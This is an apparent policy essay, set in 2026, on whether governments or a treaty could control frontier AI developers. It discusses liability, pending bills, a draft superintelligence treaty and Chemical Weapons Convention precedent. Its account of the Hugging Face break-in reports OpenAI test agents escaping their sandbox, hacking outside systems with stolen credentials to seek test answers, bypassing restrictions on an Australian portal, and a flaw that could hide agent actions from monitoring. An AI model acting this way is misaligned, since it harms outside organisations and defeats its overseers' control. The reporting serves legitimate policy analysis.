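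There is no public evidence that officials asked for either pause. OpenAI's August announcement mentions no government request. In September, President Trump was arguing against slowing down, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House had told OpenAI earlier in the summer to hold back its stronger models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but that instruction concerned their release.

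Officials may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, state attorneys general were asking about the break-in, and OpenAI wanted federal approval for its next release. The company therefore had good reasons to appear careful, besides any concern about safety. But it decided when to stop, what to exempt and when it was safe to start again.

Anthropic decided differently, arguing in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, though they too had broken into outside systems during tests. No outside authority could decide which company had judged the risk correctly.

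### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a test called ExploitGym. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they guessed Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

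The agents first tried to escape on July 9 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, according to Reuters reporting in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. On July 9, OpenAI also opened GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the agents, to the public with the administration's approval. Officials had influenced when customers could use Sol, but OpenAI needed nobody's approval to run it with weaker safeguards in its own tests.

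Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder. On July 16 it published an account of the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after reading Hugging Face's post, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

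In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. It later acknowledged in a technical report that it had not known of the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the security team traced the activity once it knew what to look for. Either way, the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents had carried it out.

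OpenAI identified itself publicly on July 21. Two days later, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). By then the attack had been over for ten days. Even an official with the authority to stop OpenAI's tests would have had no reason to do so in time.

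A committee of OpenAI's own board oversaw the review of the break-in, but the government still had influence over the company's next launch. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington in late July and that OpenAI was seeking approval to release its most powerful model.

Other authorities learned later about incidents that affected them. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and that Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

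### Lawsuits and subpoenas after the break-in

State officials responded first. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bonta opened an investigation and sued on November 16, four months after the attack.

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem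 that every major laboratory has identified. That is a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it may help California show that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Bonta claims (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. A California appeals court allowed one against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The limited damage at Hugging Face, whose chief executive believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent, also makes Bonta's case harder. The suit cites what Bonta calls "80 known incidents" to try to show a pattern (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

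The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is a strong way to find out what happened because a company can't simply decline it, as it could a voluntary review. But the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that honestly described a dangerous experiment might not have deceived anyone.

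In these cases, governments rely on laws that apply after harm or misconduct. The prospect of paying for damage is meant to make developers careful. The advantages are that officials don't have to predict which experiments are dangerous, and companies that do no harm avoid the cost of getting permission.

Compensation can't undo deaths, but the main weakness of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a training run has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is no more than $1 billion. If it expects to earn $2 billion from the run, it has a financial reason to go ahead.

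A lawsuit can still lead to an order that restricts a developer before it acts. If California wins its case against OpenAI, a judge could require the company to prove that its test environments are secure before using them. FTC settlements often require outside assessments for as long as 20 years. A court order would bind only the company in the case, and probably only after years of litigation.

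### Powers that lawmakers and Amodei want

Several proposals would let officials act earlier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.

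| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
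| Amodei's proposal | Requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside companies, lets the government block risky training, and delays the use of a much stronger model to build the next one, perhaps by 60 to 90 days |

The proposals are reasonable evidence that the people making them think these powers are missing or too uncertain to rely on. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the Hugging Face case closely, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. Amodei's suggestions are notable because they would restrict training and AI research at his own company. But they would also restrict his competitors, and Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a leading company shape the rules to its advantage.

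OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but does not specify who should enforce this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and promises proposals on the pace of development.

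Some of the proposals would not have helped in July, because officials could not have blocked a model whose behaviour they didn't know about. Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had a better chance if they could see the agents' activity. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Whether existing powers would be enough

The same events may also show a failure to use existing powers. In June, the Commerce Department stopped access to Anthropic's best models within hours, and OpenAI delayed a launch when officials asked. If the president wanted a training run to stop, he could call the developer's chief executive, threaten export controls that would exclude foreign researchers, or try an order under the Defense Production Act. Trump's refusal to slow AI development suggests that he didn't want to stop training, rather than that he tried and failed.

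This argument is persuasive for a large training run that officials know about weeks in advance. Few developers would want to defy a determined president, even if the president's legal power to stop them were doubtful, and OpenAI has shown that it can halt its own training. A new statute would also achieve little if the president refused to enforce it.

The argument is much weaker for AI research or tests inside a company, because officials would have to know what is happening before they could order a developer to stop, and they would need a way to check that it had. The voluntary review gives them early access to some models but doesn't let them continuously monitor what those models do at the company. In July, better information would probably have been more useful than another power to issue orders.

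### Technical knowledge, staff and campaign money

A developer decides what outside experts can see. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the break-in, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune, OpenAI limited their work to events between July 7 and 13, which left out the unauthorised traffic its engineers had seen in May. In a separate review, the two groups found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

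Governments have few people and little money for this work. The European Commission has only a small unit for evaluating models, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That investigation may therefore have cost more than the institute's 2024 funding.

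Developers and their backers also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The $125 million is a large sum for a congressional race, though less than OpenAI planned to spend on computing each day in 2026. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

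The industry's campaign spending does not seem to have produced a Congress friendly to it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November's elections, that groups favouring safety rules did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

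## Whether a treaty would shift control or formalise it

Congress could pass any of the bills before it without consulting another country. If national law can give officials all the control they want over developers, it is fair to ask what a treaty would add. One argument for thinking it would add very little has four steps:

1. Governments can already find out what developers are doing, stop them and direct them.
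2. A treaty binds states, so it can reach a company only through that company's own government.
3. Governments will use the powers they have when they see a good reason to.
4. A treaty would therefore leave control over developers where it is, and would only formalise it.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, but parts of it are common. In *License to model* (2026), a review of the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees oversight increasingly happening through existing legal powers and informal coordination. Cheng and Katzke predicted something similar in 2024. Neither claims that a treaty would be pointless. By contrast, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues thought in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that existing laws might achieve some of the goals of a national system for tracking and licensing frontier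 models, but that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

The claim that a treaty reaches companies only through their governments is the safest of the four. Some treaties take effect in American courts without an act of Congress, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that others create no domestic law until Congress acts. Enforcing a treaty against companies with fines or prison terms would require a statute. A treaty could still shift control, because a government might carry it out by passing a law it would not otherwise have passed, and that law could give it new power over its own companies.

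### A strict draft treaty and existing American law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, has published a detailed draft treaty against which governments' existing powers can be checked. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, with a technical body under it doing the daily work. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

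| Duty | What the draft requires | Does US law already allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No new training above 10²⁴ operations, and prior approval above 10²² | A ban is doubtful, and no agency can license training |
| Chip registration | Every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents on a register within 120 days, in a declared facility | Probably yes for a register, but not for moving the chips |
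| Inspection | Continuous checks at data centres, and access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Partly for American officials; for foreign ones, only if the owner agrees |
| Research limits | No research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train | Mostly no |

The training limit would end frontier development as it exists today. It is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much computation as the limit allows. The Defense Production Act might barely support an order against one dangerous training run, but a permanent ban on an industry's main activity goes much further, and courts would expect Congress to have clearly authorised it.

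The approval rule is even further from existing law. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so the rule would cover university groups as well as OpenAI. All of them would have to hand over their code and data, then wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Chip registration is closest to what the US government has already done, since Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large clusters to report them. The draft's threshold is roughly 6,000 times lower, at about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. A president could probably restore the reporting requirement and lower the threshold if Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. Governments would also have to make some owners move small clusters into monitored facilities, though the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the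 United States could do this through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for payment, but Congress would have to authorise that too.

American officials have some power to inspect premises, but no law lets a Chinese official into a private data centre in Texas against the owner's wishes. Export law might even hinder an inspection, because showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can be a deemed export.

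The limits on research would need the most new law. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents such as deemed exports, secrecy orders on patents and the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design. None of these would stop an American citizen in the United States from developing a better training method with private money and using it. The draft treaty would require governments to pass or amend laws to punish forbidden research. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how to restrict dangerous AI, warns of challenges under the First Amendment and administrative law, but concludes that careful legislation could survive them. A treaty would not remove the free speech problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion concluded that a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

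The claim that governments already have the powers this draft requires is therefore mostly wrong for the United States. It is probably closer to the truth for China, whose government could presumably already order a developer to end a training run. The treaty might then change the relationship between state and company much more in the United States than in China.

A defender of the formalising argument could fairly object that this is an extreme treaty, and the argument is strongest for a treaty that imposes few obligations. One that committed governments only to testing models before release and telling each other about serious incidents would need far less new law, since American and British institutes already run such tests. But companies agree to those tests voluntarily. If the treaty required a test of every frontier model, the United States would still need a way to compel a developer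 that refused.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention required of companies

Congress has previously created new powers over private companies to carry out a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, noted that earlier arms control treaties had little direct effect on private industry, with rare exceptions such as inspections of missile plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature that January, had to affect industry directly because ordinary companies handle many of the ingredients of chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas.

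The Senate approved the convention in 1997. Congress then passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which gave the government several new powers over private companies and individuals:

- **Reports.** Anyone in the United States who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports the chemicals that the convention covers has to keep records and send reports to the government. According to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, about 100 American facilities had enough of one group of chemicals to have to declare what they made, in what quantities, for what purpose and what they planned to make next.
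- **Inspections.** Foreign inspectors from the convention's own organisation can enter private plants, accompanied by an FBI agent. An owner can refuse them for any reason, but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. If another country suspects a violation and demands an inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
- **Penalties.** Obstructing an authorised inspection costs up to $25,000 a day, and failing to keep records costs up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone who makes or keeps a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years.

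Congress also protected the companies. Inspectors normally can't look at research, pricing or patent data, and they can't send samples to a laboratory abroad. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can seek compensation from the US government. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies aren't allowed to join inspections, presumably to keep them from becoming searches for other offences.

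Much of the work of implementing the convention went to the Commerce Department, which can write rules and obtain warrants, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The same department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the authority it received in 1998 was explicit and came with detailed limits on its use.

This is good evidence against the formalising argument. Although the treaty reached companies only through their government, the government gained new powers over them. Congress could have required most of the reports without a treaty, but the treaty gave it a reason to act. Scher and colleagues give the similar example of the Montreal Protocol, after which Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

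An AI treaty may not go as smoothly. The American law came almost six years after the convention opened for signature and about eighteen months after it took effect. A delay of six years would span several generations of frontier models. The chemical industry also supported the convention, which left its main business intact, whereas the draft on superintelligence would forbid frontier developers from doing the work their investors are funding. And an AI treaty could hardly exempt research data from inspection, since inspectors would expect to find evidence of forbidden research there.

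The act's most worrying provision as a precedent lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A president could plausibly make that claim about almost any data centre that trains frontier models. China would expect the same exception, and together the two countries could block inspections of most of the important sites.

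### Missouri v. Holland and Bond v. United States

A treaty can also expand the range of laws Congress may pass. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves other matters to the states. In the 1910s, federal judges struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they found that no power on the list covered it. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged that law and lost in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a valid treaty left "no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carried it out, as quoted in The New York Times.

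A prosecution under the chemical weapons act gave the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the property of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Bond argued that the act did not cover such an assault and that, if it did, Congress had exceeded its powers. With the second argument, she was asking the Court to overrule *Holland*, as Marquette University Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) explains.

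In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court accepted the first argument and left the second undecided. According to ASIL, it held that Congress would have to say more clearly that it meant to reach a "purely local" crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power could not support the prosecution. *Missouri v. Holland* is still the law, but it looks less secure than it did before *Bond*.

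This uncertainty probably matters little for frontier AI. Congress can also regulate interstate commerce, a power that was not at issue in *Bond*, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses chips from Taiwan is clearly not purely local. The treaty power might matter for regulating someone who trains small models at home on 17 H100s and sells nothing. Even then, Congress would have a good case under the commerce power, because in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court let it ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use.

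Constitutional law gives some support to the view that a treaty would formalise control rather than shift it. Congress can regulate developers without a treaty, so a treaty would mainly change its willingness to do so.

### Why governments may not use the powers they have

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the premise that governments will use their powers. The US government acted quickly against Anthropic's product, but there is no public evidence that it tried to stop any training. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that the government also missed its own deadline for a framework to prevent further crises.

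President Trump did not want to slow AI down, but a president who did would still have to consider competition from China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones on average.

A treaty could change a government's decision about whether to pause without giving it any new power over its companies. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each value a joint pause at 10, pausing alone at 0, and carrying on at 6 whatever the other does. If a government thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* to it on average, so it should pause only if *p* is above 60%. Inspections under a treaty that raised its confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore lead it to pause.

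These numbers are based on the assumption that neither government would take advantage of the other's pause. If each would most like to continue while its rival stops, knowing that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to cheat, so inspections have to come with penalties.

Governments could try to reassure each other without a treaty by restricting their own companies and watching each other's data centres by satellite. This might work for large sites. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Satellites can show that a data centre is drawing power, but not whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. Inspectors would need to go inside to find out, and no government can send them into another country's data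 centres without permission. Access for foreign inspectors is the clearest thing a treaty offers that national law can't.

National law is also harder to apply to foreign models. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that an American power to switch models off would work fully only on closed models that a company hosts. Restricting models outside American jurisdiction might require sanctions or remedies under international law.

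Inspections would become harder over time. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and a cluster small enough to escape registration could train it in under ten days. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training.

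Some of their assumptions are already out of date. In 2025 they thought existing models could do little to advance AI research, so the world could safely keep using them. By November 2026 there was evidence that AI had greatly accelerated development work at Anthropic. They had warned that once models could do this, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them, which would take more invasive monitoring. A treaty with the same aim would therefore now need to be stricter than their draft.

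Someone who accepts all this could still argue that a treaty would not shift control, because a president who could halt a training run but chooses not to is perhaps already in control. This is partly a dispute about the word "control". But if no president will ever halt a run while China carries on, the company decides in practice whether the run continues, and a treaty that removed the president's reason for holding back would take that decision away from the company. For anyone worried about what the company might train, this matters more than whether the president's formal powers have changed.

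### Duties that bind the state

Although a treaty would give a government more power over its developers, it would also take away some of its discretion over how to use that power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict one company's models and leave its competitors alone. Under the draft treaty, the United States would have to stop every training run above the limit, including one that the Pentagon wanted.

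Governments can still leave treaties. The draft lets a country withdraw with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, much as older arms control agreements do. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The draft tries to deter withdrawal by requiring a departing country to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Even after it leaves, other members could use sabotage or military force against it if it worked towards superintelligence. The United States and China seem very unlikely to dismantle their own data centres when leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

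Enforcement would be weak because the treaty's Executive Council would act only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a finding that it had broken the rules. The other could then impose sanctions, threaten force or withdraw. The treaty would still constrain both governments somewhat, because one that withdrew openly would have to give a year's notice, whereas a president can drop a purely national policy overnight, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty.

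A treaty's prohibitions could outlast an administration if Congress wrote them into law, but its inspections might not. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but leaving one is much easier. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to stop him. A president can't repeal an act of Congress, so if the United States left the Chemical Weapons Convention, possessing a chemical weapon would still be a federal crime. But a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection only while the convention is in force for the United States, so foreign inspectors would lose their right of entry.

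A Congress that wanted durable control over American developers could therefore get most of it from an ordinary statute. The treaty would give a president more reason to keep the policy, since abandoning it would anger partners and leave a rival free to resume the work it had stopped, but it would not prevent a determined president from abandoning it.

### States without developers, and an international body

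Countries without frontier developers have very little influence over how companies train models that may affect them. They may also hear of incidents late, as Australia did with the OpenAI agent on its government portal. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A treaty that made governments share reports of serious incidents would at least help these countries learn about them.

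How much say smaller countries got would depend on who wrote the treaty. Under the draft, other members could make suggestions and join debates by invitation, but the Executive Council could amend the agreement without their vote. Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports both). The draft would require almost any useful pool to be in a monitored facility and follow rules that Washington and Beijing had agreed. Smaller countries might have less freedom than they do now.

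Giving every country an equal vote would solve this problem, but the United States and China might refuse to join. The treaty would then bind only governments that have no frontier developer to regulate.

An international body could also take decisions away from both companies and their governments. In the draft, the technical body could order a pause in a training run it had already approved if the model showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, its director could lower the training limits immediately for up to 30 days. The clearest shift in control concerns medium-sized runs (10²² to 10²⁴ operations). Inspectors from both leading countries must approve each one, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's run even if the company and the US government both wanted it to go ahead.

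But states rarely give international bodies this much power, and they keep ways to take it back. The United States could veto the technical body's decisions in the council, though a veto would not force the Chinese inspector to sign. American courts may also be reluctant to enforce an international body's later decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about an ozone-damaging pesticide was an international political commitment that American judges could not enforce as law. For a technical body's rulings to bind Anthropic, Congress would probably have to say so in a statute, and some judges might doubt that it has the power to do that.

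### Where international talks stand

No government is close to signing anything like the draft. At the Barbados summit on November 23, 2026, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. It could start with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that the companies that build the systems must be held accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This is a request to governments, and a framework need not be a treaty. A year would also be exceptionally fast, judging by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

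Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scher and colleagues suggest an incident channel as an early step towards a treaty. Other early steps they suggest, such as warning each other before major training runs, would require more of both governments, and neither has publicly agreed to them.

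Six other countries, including France and Canada, signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, alongside ten companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but the declaration has no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

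David Sacks has argued that the White House Accord is better than waiting for an international agreement. This is a reasonable point about speed, since no treaty could have moved as quickly as the accord did. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner for Xi in September and then drafted it. Six companies had signed by the end of the month. The administration's task force has since met them and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

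But the accord can't replace a treaty. It commits no Chinese developer and gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre, so it can't reassure a president who fears that China will carry on. It doesn't cover every American company either, since Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. OpenAI, which did sign, had already said in response to Trump's June order that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", as quoted by Haug Partners. Sacks's argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the government could hold the companies to the accord while it negotiates with China.
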